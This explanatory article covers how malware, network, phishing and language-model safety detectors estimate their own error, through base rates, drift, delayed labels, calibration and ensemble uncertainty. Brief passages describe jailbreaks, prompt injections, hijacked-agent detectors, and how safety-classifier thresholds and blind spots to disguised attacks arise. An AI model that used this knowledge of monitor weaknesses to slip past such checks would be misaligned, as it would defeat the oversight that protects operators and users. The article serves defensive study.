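# How AI threat detectors can estimate and report their own likelihood of failure

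## What a threat detector reports and how it fails

A threat detector is a model that labels events, such as files, network connections, emails or chatbot prompts, as malicious or benign. Antivirus products, mail filters and the safety systems around large language models contain such detectors. Most detectors compute a score for each event and flag the event if its score exceeds a set threshold.

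Every threat detector makes mistakes, which its developers can count before deployment by testing it on labeled data. After deployment, operators get few true labels, while attackers change their methods and ordinary users change their habits. Operators would therefore like the detector to indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and their usefulness depends heavily on how rare attacks are and what has changed since training.

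### What goes in and what comes out

Detectors of malicious files usually work from a list of measurements taken without running the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, turns each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. They cover such things as the file's size, how random its bytes look, the contents of its headers, the presence of 76 telling strings and the details of its digital signature. A fairly ordinary classifier trained on a year of these files caught 94.48% of the malware from the following twelve weeks while flagging 1% of the benign files. The score depends only on these numbers, so two programs with identical values get identical scores even if they behave differently when run.

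Network detectors mostly take flows as input. A flow is a sequence of packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. Wu et al. (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, describe the tool that most researchers use to summarise each flow in 80 statistics, such as its duration and the gaps between packets. The statistics leave out the packets' contents because, according to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), encryption hides the contents, privacy rules restrict inspection, and there is too much traffic to examine in full.

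*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) detects phishing by combining rules about the sender's domain, the links and the wording with a measure of how closely an email resembles known phishing. It gives each email a risk score between 0 and 1, then one of three verdicts: phishing, benign or "needs review". Hakim and colleagues state that the score only ranks emails. An email scored 0.8 is more suspicious than one scored 0.7, but this does not mean that 80% of emails scored 0.8 are phishing.

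Safety classifiers screen what people send to language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts malicious prompts into four families: plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (which use role-play or clever framing to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email or web page for the model to obey) and attempts to extract hidden system information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built for its own models. They process the prompt, then the reply as the model generates it. The developers set thresholds to produce a chosen flag rate, such as 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. A flag rate is easy to measure because it requires no true labels, but it doesn't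 distinguish correct flags from mistaken ones.

### Counting errors when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector screens a million events a day and 100 of them are attacks. The base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of malicious events (its recall) and 0.1% of benign events (its false positive rate). These figures determine a table of outcomes, called a confusion matrix.

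| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses ten attacks, a miss rate of 10%. Of its roughly 1,090 alerts, 90 are real, so its precision (the share of alerts that are real) is about 8%. Its accuracy over all events is 99.9%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%.

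Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

When attacks are rare, the share of alerts that are real depends mainly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would barely help in the example, since only 100 of 1,100 alerts, or 9%, would be real. To make half the alerts real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Axelsson worked out this argument for intrusion detection in 2000, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats the later literature on excessive alerts as a response to it. Antivirus companies demand low false positive rates for the same reason. Production systems tolerate a rate of 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved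 Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021). At 0.001%, the example would produce 100 alerts, of which 90 would be real.

Many evaluations do not show how a low base rate reduces precision. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which does not depend on the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors of hijacked agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks and have been diverted by an attacker to other ends. One detector had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or roughly twelve false alerts for each true one. In the eleven published evaluations that they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

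The operator also has to set the threshold before seeing the data it will apply to, so the actual false positive rate can differ from the target. Nguyen and colleagues set one malware detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% and got 0.149% on new files. In the running example, that would produce about 1,490 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. They also warn against trusting a measured rate based on fewer than about 100 expected false positives, so checking a rate of 0.001% takes about ten million files.

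Real alert queues can be much worse than the example. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. Analysts there received an average of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, depending on the period, and about 0.01% of the alerts related to a successful attack. The alerts came from hand-written rules, not a learned model. Their precision depends on what counts as an attack, because about 27% of them reflected real attempts that failed, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation.

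### Three ways the data can change

All these figures depend on future events resembling the test data. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it now receives, and a shift that develops over time is called drift. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift in *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020).

When the inputs change, some features become more or less common, but what they imply stays the same. In the phishing study, Hakim and colleagues took conventional trained detectors, set their thresholds to flag 1% of legitimate messages in older public mail, and applied them to a 2025 collection. The detectors flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate mail in that collection. They still ranked phishing above legitimate messages quite well, but the thresholds were now in the wrong place. A hospital with 10,000 legitimate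 emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it expected, so it would notice the problem.

When the base rate changes, the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision changes. If the 100 daily attacks in the example fall to 10, the detector produces 9 real alerts among about 1,009, and precision drops below 1%. If they rise to 1,000, it produces 900 real alerts among about 1,900, and precision rises to nearly half. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that an operator who checks only high-value decision points can raise the effective base rate, and precision with it.

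The third kind is a change in what the same features indicate. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family that looks exactly like benign software in the features the detector uses. A malicious messaging app, for instance, could request the permissions every messaging app requests and do its harm through something the features do not record. Feature values that almost always indicated benign software would then sometimes indicate malware. Moving the threshold cannot help, because the malicious and benign apps get the same score. Only new features or outside context could separate them.

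These changes usually occur together. *ADAPT* (2025) finds that both the inputs and their meaning drift increasingly over time in two well-known collections of Android apps. In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) trained a standard classifier on traffic from a trans-Pacific link in January 2011 and tested it on traffic from January 2021. Its AUC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance; the same type of classifier reached 0.90 after training on 2021 data. It is hard to tell how much each kind of change contributed to that loss, and some of it may come from the labelling, which was done by automatic anomaly detectors. Barbero and colleagues say that such attribution is extremely difficult in practice, which is why security papers tend to call all three kinds "concept drift". The distinction still matters for self-reporting because the three kinds differ in how much they affect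 what the operator can observe.

### Labels that come late or not at all

Shift would be a manageable nuisance if operators learned every evening which verdicts had been wrong. They do not.

It can take months to establish whether a file is malicious. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products over each submitted file, and they queried each file again at least 90 days after its first submission before settling its label. They collected 6,315 files that no product flagged at first and that at least five unrelated products flagged later. An evaluation based on the first day's results would have labelled these files benign and counted a detector as correct for passing them. On these files, the AUC of their own classifier fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, which means it ranked a malicious file below a benign one about fifteen times as often.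 *SEED* (2026), which deals with malware detectors that keep learning after deployment, likewise allows weeks to several months for such labels to stabilise.

In other cases, only the events the detector flagged have labels. Microsoft asked customers to grade alerts from an AI detection agent in its Security Copilot product, and *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that 80.1% of 1,088 graded alerts were correct. These grades are useful evidence about precision but give no information about recall, because customers can't grade an alert that never appeared. In the running example, a team could check all 1,090 alerts and learn nothing about the ten missed attacks, which are among the 998,910 events the detector passed. Checking passed events at random would find about one missed attack per 100,000 events checked.

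Some labels never arrive, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls infinite latency. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could not explain about 24% of the alerts even with the analysts' help. Of eleven successful attacks in the period, four raised no relevant alert, and the centre heard of them from account owners or through other channels. The eleven include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Investigations took 53 days on average.

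When labels are missing, a detector can fail silently, meaning that it loses accuracy without changing any of the signals the operator sees. Suppose that new attackers add 100 attacks a day to the running example, using malware whose features match those of benign software. The detector flags these attacks at the same very low rate as benign software. Recall falls from 90% to about 45%, but the operator still gets about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 are real. Or suppose that half of the original attacks switch to the new malware. Real alerts drop from 90 to 45, but they would drop just as far if half the original attacks had stopped, and the operator cannot tell from the alerts alone which happened.

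Solozobov (2026) produced the effect deliberately in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, by injecting artificial drift into a dataset of about 590,000 payment transactions and monitoring it without labels. The monitoring detected changed inputs every time, but it detected nothing when he changed which transactions were fraudulent and left the inputs as they were. A procedure that examines only inputs cannot detect a change that leaves them the same.

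### Four kinds of self-report

A detector, or the software around it, can still report on its own reliability. It can attach a probability to a single decision, warn that an input is unfamiliar, or withhold a decision. It can also raise an alarm about the system as a whole or estimate the system's overall error. These reports are easy to confuse, and having one does not provide the others.

A probability estimates how likely a verdict is to be right, provided that the stated numbers match observed frequencies (calibration). It does not indicate whether the detector's training covered similar cases. Abbasi and colleagues trained one detector on agent sessions that contained only familiar tools, so training never adjusted the placeholder that the detector substitutes for an unknown tool. When fewer than about half of the tool calls involved familiar tools, the detector performed worse than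 simpler ones it had previously beaten, but it still produced one ordinary-looking score per session.

A warning that an input is unfamiliar has the opposite limitation, because detectors often judge unfamiliar inputs correctly. The EMBER2024 test data include 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data. Joyce and colleagues' classifier did worse on these files than on familiar malware, but it still ranked most of them above nearly all the benign files. Flagging all of them as unfamiliar would have been accurate, but it would have been a poor way to predict the classifier's errors.

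A detector that abstains, or declines to decide, hands the event to an analyst or another system. In one version of Anthropic's safeguards, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. That percentage depends on where the developers set the threshold. It does not measure the probability that any particular exchange was harmful, or the share of harmful exchanges in the other 90%.

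An estimate for the whole system may be accurate but no use for judging a single case. The grades from Microsoft's customers imply that about one alert in five was wrong, but they don't identify which ones. An alarm is even less specific. Solozobov's monitoring could show that the transactions had changed, but not which decisions were worse as a result, and some changes in the inputs don't reduce accuracy.

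## Turning a score into a probability

Many detectors, like the phishing detector CyberCane, produce scores that only rank events. To turn these scores into probabilities, a developer has to fit a function to a sample of events whose true labels are known. The fitting is quick, and the function usually works on events that resemble the sample, but it often fails on new kinds of attack.

### Measuring calibration

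A detector is calibrated if, among the events to which it assigns a probability p, the share of attacks is also p:

P(attack | stated probability = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the same condition for models that choose among several labels. The number is then the model's confidence in the label it chose, and about 80 of every 100 choices made with confidence 0.8 should be right.

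Few events share the same probability, so researchers sort them into bins of similar probabilities and compare each bin's average probability with its average outcome. Twenty made-up events are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Stated probability of attack | Events | Attacks | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

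The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the events:

ECE = (10/20 × 0.1) + (5/20 × 0) + (5/20 × 0.3) = 0.125

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign event. A stated probability of 0.1 adds 0.81 to the total if the event was an attack and 0.01 if it was benign. The twenty terms sum to 4.55, so the Brier score is about 0.228. Lower is better for both measures.

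ECE and the Brier score can disagree. Suppose the detector ignored its inputs and gave all twenty events 0.4, the overall share of attacks. Its ECE would be zero, even though it could no longer tell attacks from benign events. Its Brier score would rise to 0.24, because that score also depends on how well the detector separates the two. For this reason, *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a study of web-attack detectors, reports calibration error together with AUC. ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its results against the Brier score and another measure that needs no bins.

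### Three ways to recalibrate

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, so they needed little correction. By 2017 this was no longer true. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers and found that the 110-layer network was more accurate than the 5-layer one but had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9%. They argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, and that large networks have the capacity to do so.

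The usual remedies leave the detector unchanged and fit a small function to its outputs, using labelled events held out from training. Most work on the logit of the detector's score p, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number, T. The developer picks the T that minimises log loss on the labelled events. Log loss grows steeply when the model gives the true label a low probability. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.09, while 0.5 stays the same. The ranking of the events doesn't change, and neither does any decision made at a threshold of 0.5. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network to 1.3%.

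Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces the score z with az + b. Adding b can move events across the 0.5 threshold and change the decisions made there, but the events keep the same ranking as long as a is positive.

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error. On the twenty events above, it would turn 0.1 into 0.2, leave 0.6 unchanged and turn 0.9 into 0.6. The ECE on those events would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. However, ten events that had two different probabilities would now share one, so the detector could no longer rank the upper group above the middle one. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, but is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling. An ECE of zero means very little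 when a step is based on only five events.

Recalibration can make a poor detector's probabilities match observed frequencies more closely without making it better at detecting threats. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, tested models that answer a fixed question about a text with a probability. They asked one model, CLM-8B, whether a Windows program was malware, based on a text description of it. Isotonic regression reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.369 to 0.048, but with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it still caught only 8.8% of the malware. A small classifier they trained on CLM-8B's internal representation of each file caught 90.9% and had an ECE of 0.012 before recalibration.

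*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for prompt injections. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, from 0.821 to 0.571 on a test collection in which 88% of the examples were attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier missed the same 39,119 of 41,981 attacks before and after scaling. The average attack probability on those misses rose from 0.011 to 0.287, which is some improvement, since a reader would at least be less sure that the prompts were harmless. For benign prompts that resemble attacks, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that scaling roughly halved the ECE of two detectors but did not change their false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5. A map that preserves the order of scores also cannot improve their ranking, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that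 temperature scaling does little to help a model choose which cases to hand over.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train detectors on data that are half attacks, because a realistic sample would contain hardly any. The resulting probabilities then apply to settings where half of all events are attacks. If developers know the real base rate, they can correct the probabilities with a short calculation.

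The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99. For an event with score s, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of attack given s = [P(s | attack) / P(s | benign)] × [base rate / (1 − base rate)]

The first bracket, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often attacks receive this score than benign events do. It does not depend on how many attacks there are. The second bracket is the prior odds, which depend on nothing else. If only the base rate differs between training and deployment, then

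new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A detector trained on balanced data has old prior odds of 1. If it gives an event a score of 0.99, the old odds are 99. If one event in 10,000 is really an attack, the new prior odds are 1/9,999, and the new odds are 99/9,999, or about 0.0099. That is a probability of about 0.01. The detector is no worse than before, because an attack is still 99 times as likely as a benign event to receive this score. The probability is low because there are 9,999 benign events for every attack.

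The same arithmetic gives the 8% precision in the earlier example of a million events and 100 attacks. An alert there had a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001 = 900. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 100/999,900 gives odds of 0.09, or a probability of 8%.

On the logit scale, the correction adds a constant, here log(1/9,999), or about −9.2. It is therefore Platt scaling in which a is 1 and the developer calculates b instead of fitting it.

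The correction also magnifies small errors at the top of the scale. On balanced data, a detector that confused 0.99 with 0.999 would add less than 0.01 to its ECE. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the correction turns those scores into 0.01 and 0.09. Basciano and colleagues measured ECE as if half the files were malware, so even with their best value, 0.006, the corrected probabilities could still be off by more than a factor of ten.

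The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the operator knows the new base rate. An error there carries over almost directly into the result. At one attack in 1,000, the same 0.99 becomes 0.09. The second is that attacks still look like the old attacks and benign events like the old benign events. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), which deals with loan defaults, points out that the standard corrections assume this, and treats a changed base rate as one candidate explanation to be tested. The second assumption is often false in security. When a new malware family imitates benign software, the likelihood ratio is out of date, and adjusting the prior odds cannot correct it.

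### From a probability to an alert

A probability becomes useful when it determines what to do. Let a false positive cost c_FP and a miss cost c_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If an event is an attack with probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and passing it costs p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, that is, when p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

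A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a false positive and a miss cost the same. Suppose a false positive wastes $10 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $10,000. The threshold is then 10/10,010, or about 0.001. An event with a probability of 0.01 after base-rate correction easily deserves an alert, even though 99 of every 100 such alerts will be false. On the detector's original scale, which assumes balanced classes, the same threshold is about 0.91. An operator who forgot the base-rate correction and applied 0.001 to the original scores could flag much of the benign traffic.

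*Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) sets the threshold of a network detector from relative costs in this way. The rule assumes that somebody will look at every alert above the threshold, which analysts with full queues can't guarantee. Kisielewicz and colleagues instead fix the share of benign requests that a second stage can examine, such as 5% or 0.1%, and set the threshold to match. This needs only a ranking, so the quality of the probabilities doesn't affect the decision, although it still matters to anyone who reads them.

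### What the average hides

ECE weights each bin by the number of events in it, and when attacks are rare, nearly all of those events are benign. In the example with 100 attacks among a million events, a detector that gave every event a probability of zero would have an ECE of 0.0001. That would be lower than the ECE of almost every published detector, even though zero is the worst possible estimate for each attack.

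Per-class measures are a partial answer. Class-wise ECE treats each class as a yes-or-no question, compares the probability given to that class with how often it occurs, and averages over the classes with equal weight, so a rare attack type counts as much as ordinary traffic. *A Federated Calibration Framework for ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Talpini, Civiero and colleagues) reports results by class for traffic from internet-connected devices, sorted into benign flows and nine kinds of attack. Platt scaling lowered the overall ECE considerably, but the error stayed much higher for the rarest attacks, such as ransomware, under every variant tested.

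Even a class-wise ECE can make a detector look better than it is, because it is calculated over all events, including those outside the class. If an attack type makes up 0.3% of the data, a model that always gives it a probability of zero has an ECE of 0.003 for that class. Looking only at the attacks is more revealing. Kisielewicz and colleagues measure "confident misses", the share of attacks that receive a probability below 0.05 on a scale where attacks and benign requests have equal weight. The equal weighting matters because, at a realistic base rate, a probability below 0.05 may be correct even for a well-recognised attack.

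### Intrusion detectors on old and new traffic

*When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) is the most direct test of whether detectors stay calibrated when attacks change. It tests three common classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) on two public datasets of labelled network traffic. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a 1999 dataset, with normal traffic and four categories of attack. Its official test file contains 17 types of attack that are absent from the training file. UNSW-NB15 has normal traffic and nine attack families, all of which appear in both its training and test files.

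Alalawi trained each classifier on 60% of the training file, used another 20% for recalibration, and kept the last 20% as a matched test, from the same source as the training data. The official test file provided the shifted test. The first two columns of figures below give top-label ECE, which covers only the confidence in the predicted label. The other two show how recalibration changed the shifted results.

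| Data | Classifier | Matched test | Shifted test | Shifted, temperature fitted on old data | Shifted, isotonic fitted on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD | XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
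| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

All three classifiers were well calibrated on matched data, so a developer who tested only on that data would have found nothing to fix. On the shifted NSL-KDD file, the calibration error rose from at most 0.007 to between 0.170 and 0.209. On UNSW-NB15 it reached only 0.025 to 0.068, and for the random forest it fell slightly.

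To check whether the NSL-KDD test file was simply further from its training data, Alalawi trained another model to tell old records from new ones. The model separated them with an AUC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15, so both shifts were easy to detect and the difference between them was modest. The two figures come from different features, so they can't be compared strictly. Still, the particular attacks that had arrived seem to have mattered more than how much the traffic had changed overall.

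The errors on NSL-KDD were also of the most dangerous kind, with attacks labelled as normal traffic. XGBoost made these errors confidently, so its class-wise ECE was highest for normal traffic, at 0.203. It correctly identified only 8% of "remote-to-local" attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. For "user-to-root" attacks, in which an ordinary user gains full control, the ECE was only 0.002, mostly because they make up just 67 of the 22,544 test records. The classifier identified only 10% of them.

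A second experiment removed one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data and trained XGBoost only to separate attacks from normal traffic. For most families, recall stayed at 98% or higher because the unfamiliar attacks still looked like attacks. But recall fell from 90% to 40% for "fuzzers", which bombard a program with random inputs, and the detector's average confidence that they were benign was 0.59. Fuzzers were also the family most similar to normal traffic. Alalawi presents this as an association, which is fair because the pattern rests on one family out of seven. Still, it fits the likelihood-ratio argument that an unfamiliar attack distorts the probabilities most when it resembles traffic the detector has learned to classify as benign.

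*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues, working outside security, with showing in 2019 that calibration degrades when the data shifts, even where accuracy partly holds up.

### What a hundred labels can do

Temperature scaling fitted on the original NSL-KDD traffic left XGBoost's calibration unchanged and made the random forest's worse, because it sharpened probabilities that were already too extreme. Alalawi then set aside a quarter of the new test file as labelled data and fitted isotonic regression on it, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.042 and 0.064. XGBoost's recall on remote-to-local attacks rose from 8% to 55%, while its recall on normal traffic fell from 97% to 95%.

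Isotonic regression could raise recall that much because it preserves the order of scores only within each class. With five classes, Alalawi fitted five separate step functions and rescaled the results to sum to one, so lowering an inflated probability of "normal" could make an attack label the most probable. Recalibration doesn't always raise recall, however. In the fuzzer experiment, recalibrating with labelled fuzzers in the sample lowered it slightly, from 40% to 34%.

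A quarter of the test file is 5,636 records, which is a lot for an analyst to label. Alalawi therefore repeated the exercise with smaller samples and found that 100 labelled records reduced XGBoost's ECE from 0.206 to 0.047. With 500 it was 0.035, and more labels brought no steady improvement. Talpini and colleagues likewise found that 50 labelled flows per class gave about the same overall ECE as 1,000, with a visible difference only for the rare classes. Small samples are plausibly enough for Platt scaling because it fits only two numbers per class.

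However, operators may have to label far more than 100 events where attacks are rare. Each of Alalawi's 100-record samples contained 43 normal records and 57 attacks, in proportion to the test file. At a base rate of one in 10,000, an operator who labelled events at random would have to check about 570,000 to find 57 attacks. Labelling only flagged events would be faster, but would leave out the attacks that the detector misses. The samples also contained no user-to-root attacks, and each covered only four to eight of the 17 new attack types, so the labels corrected the average but gave little information about the attack types they left out.

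Recalibration also depends on whose traffic the labels describe. Talpini and colleagues simulated ten organisations that shared a detector but saw different mixtures of attacks. The results were worse when each organisation fitted a recalibration on its own traffic than when they pooled what they had learned, and the gap was widest where their traffic differed most.

### What the errors cost

Alalawi then calculated the cost of the bad probabilities to an operator for whom a miss is r times as expensive as a false positive. The cost per event is (r × misses + false positives) / number of events, and these costs give a threshold of 1/(1 + r). These are the results for shifted NSL-KDD traffic with r = 10.

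| How the operator decides | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability, threshold 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Original probability, threshold 1/11 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Original probability, threshold tuned on new labels | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Recalibrated probability, threshold 1/11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

About 43% of the test records are benign, so flagging every event would have given an average loss of about 0.43 per event. The original probabilities gave a higher loss at both fixed thresholds. Recalibration cut XGBoost's loss at the 1/11 threshold by 92%, but so did keeping the original probabilities and tuning the threshold on the same new labels. For the random forest, tuning the threshold was clearly better. With r = 20, it gave a loss of 0.12, compared with 0.35 for recalibration.

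Most of the saving therefore came from having new labels and moving the threshold, so an operator who needs only one yes-or-no decision could skip recalibration. Recalibration is more useful when costs change or differ between systems, because an operator with calibrated probabilities can calculate each threshold from the costs instead of tuning it again. It also improved the choice among attack types, which a single threshold cannot do.

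A decision curve makes the comparison over many thresholds at once. For each threshold t it plots the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts and N is the number of events. When t is the cost-derived threshold, the factor t/(1 − t) equals c_FP/c_FN, so multiplying FP by it gives the number of detected attacks that the false alerts cancel out. In the earlier example, with 90 true and 1,000 false alerts, that number is about one at t = 0.001, and the detector is well worth having. At t = 0.1 it is 111, and the operator would do better with no detector. In Alalawi's plot for XGBoost on NSL-KDD, the recalibrated version was at least as good as the original at every threshold shown. On UNSW-NB15, where the probabilities had remained reliable, all the differences in cost were small.

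### Web attacks and general-purpose models

Both of Alalawi's collections are simulated traffic from test networks, but Kisielewicz and colleagues found the same failure in web requests recorded from real browsing, into which they inserted known attack strings. They withheld one attack family at a time from training, recalibration and the choice of threshold. One of their detectors was ModernBERT, a language model fine-tuned on the remaining families. Over ten training runs, it assigned a probability below 0.05 of being an attack to between 37% and 60% of withheld "path traversal" attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's public folder. Every run flagged at least 98.4% of the familiar attacks for closer inspection, so a test on those alone would not have revealed the failure.

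The detectors were much better at ranking the withheld attacks than at assigning them probabilities. In the main runs, the average AUC for path traversal was 0.889, so most of these attacks scored above most benign requests. But many of them fell in a range of scores where the recalibration data had contained almost nothing but benign requests, so Platt scaling gave them probabilities near zero. With temperature scaling and isotonic regression, the trained detectors still gave 20% to 33% of withheld attacks a probability below 0.05.

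Withholding an attack family affected two general-purpose decision models, Jev and Clef, far less, although neither was trained on the operator's data. After recalibration, it raised their rate of confident misses by less than half a percentage point. Their developers have not disclosed the training data, which may well include these public attack strings, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the attacks were. A good result in one setting also does not carry over to another. Jev's own probabilities had an ECE of 0.08 on the withheld web attacks, but Lan and colleagues measured 0.541 on their prompt injections, where the much higher share of attacks may account for some of the difference. Even on web requests, Jev assigned an attack probability above 0.5 to 91.8% of the benign requests in an older synthetic collection.

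## Measuring disagreement between models

A detector may give an event a 0.5 probability of being an attack because half of all events with the same features are attacks, or because its training data contained nothing similar and the number is little more than a guess. Recalibration cannot separate these cases because it uses only the single number the detector produces. Researchers try to separate them by obtaining several predictions for the same event and measuring how much they differ.

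### Several predictions for one event

The most direct method is to train an ensemble of several models for the same task and run every event through all of them. The models often share one design but start from different random settings. Their predictions end up similar where training data are plentiful but may diverge where data are sparse, because the random differences can persist there. A random forest is already an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data.

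Dropout sampling gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different part of the network, and the same event gets slightly different predictions.

Both methods approximate a Bayesian calculation. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights, w, the numbers that determine a network's output. A Bayesian network instead gives every possible set of weights a probability based on the training data, and averages over all of them:

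P(attack | event, data) = ∫ P(attack | event, w) × P(w | data) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference, a common approximation, learns a mean and a spread for each weight, draws random networks from these distributions and averages their predictions. Nguyen and colleagues credit Gal and Ghahramani with showing in 2016 that dropout sampling can be understood as a form of variational inference.

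### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an attack probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose M members give an event the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄. Three quantities follow:

predictive entropy = H(p̄)

expected entropy = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

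mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the members, and researchers use it to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Subtracting expected entropy from predictive entropy gives mutual information, which is high when the members make confident but conflicting predictions. Researchers use mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant training data.

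Three cases with two members show the difference.

| Attack probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first case, the members all rate the event as equally likely to be malicious or benign. This could happen if half of the messaging apps with a certain set of permissions were malicious. More training data of the same kind would not help. In the second case, the average is the same but the members disagree, and labelled examples of similar events would probably resolve the disagreement. A single outlying member has less effect on the mutual information in a larger ensemble. If nine members give 0.01 and one gives 0.99, the mutual information is 0.41.

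Suppose the event in the third case is a new attack disguised as benign traffic. Both members give it a 99% probability of being benign. Total uncertainty is low and disagreement is zero, so the operator gets no warning.

With two labels, predictive entropy depends only on the average probability, so ranking events by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by how close that average is to 0.5. An ensemble may produce a better average than a single model, but only the mutual information adds a new kind of signal.

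### Shared blind spots

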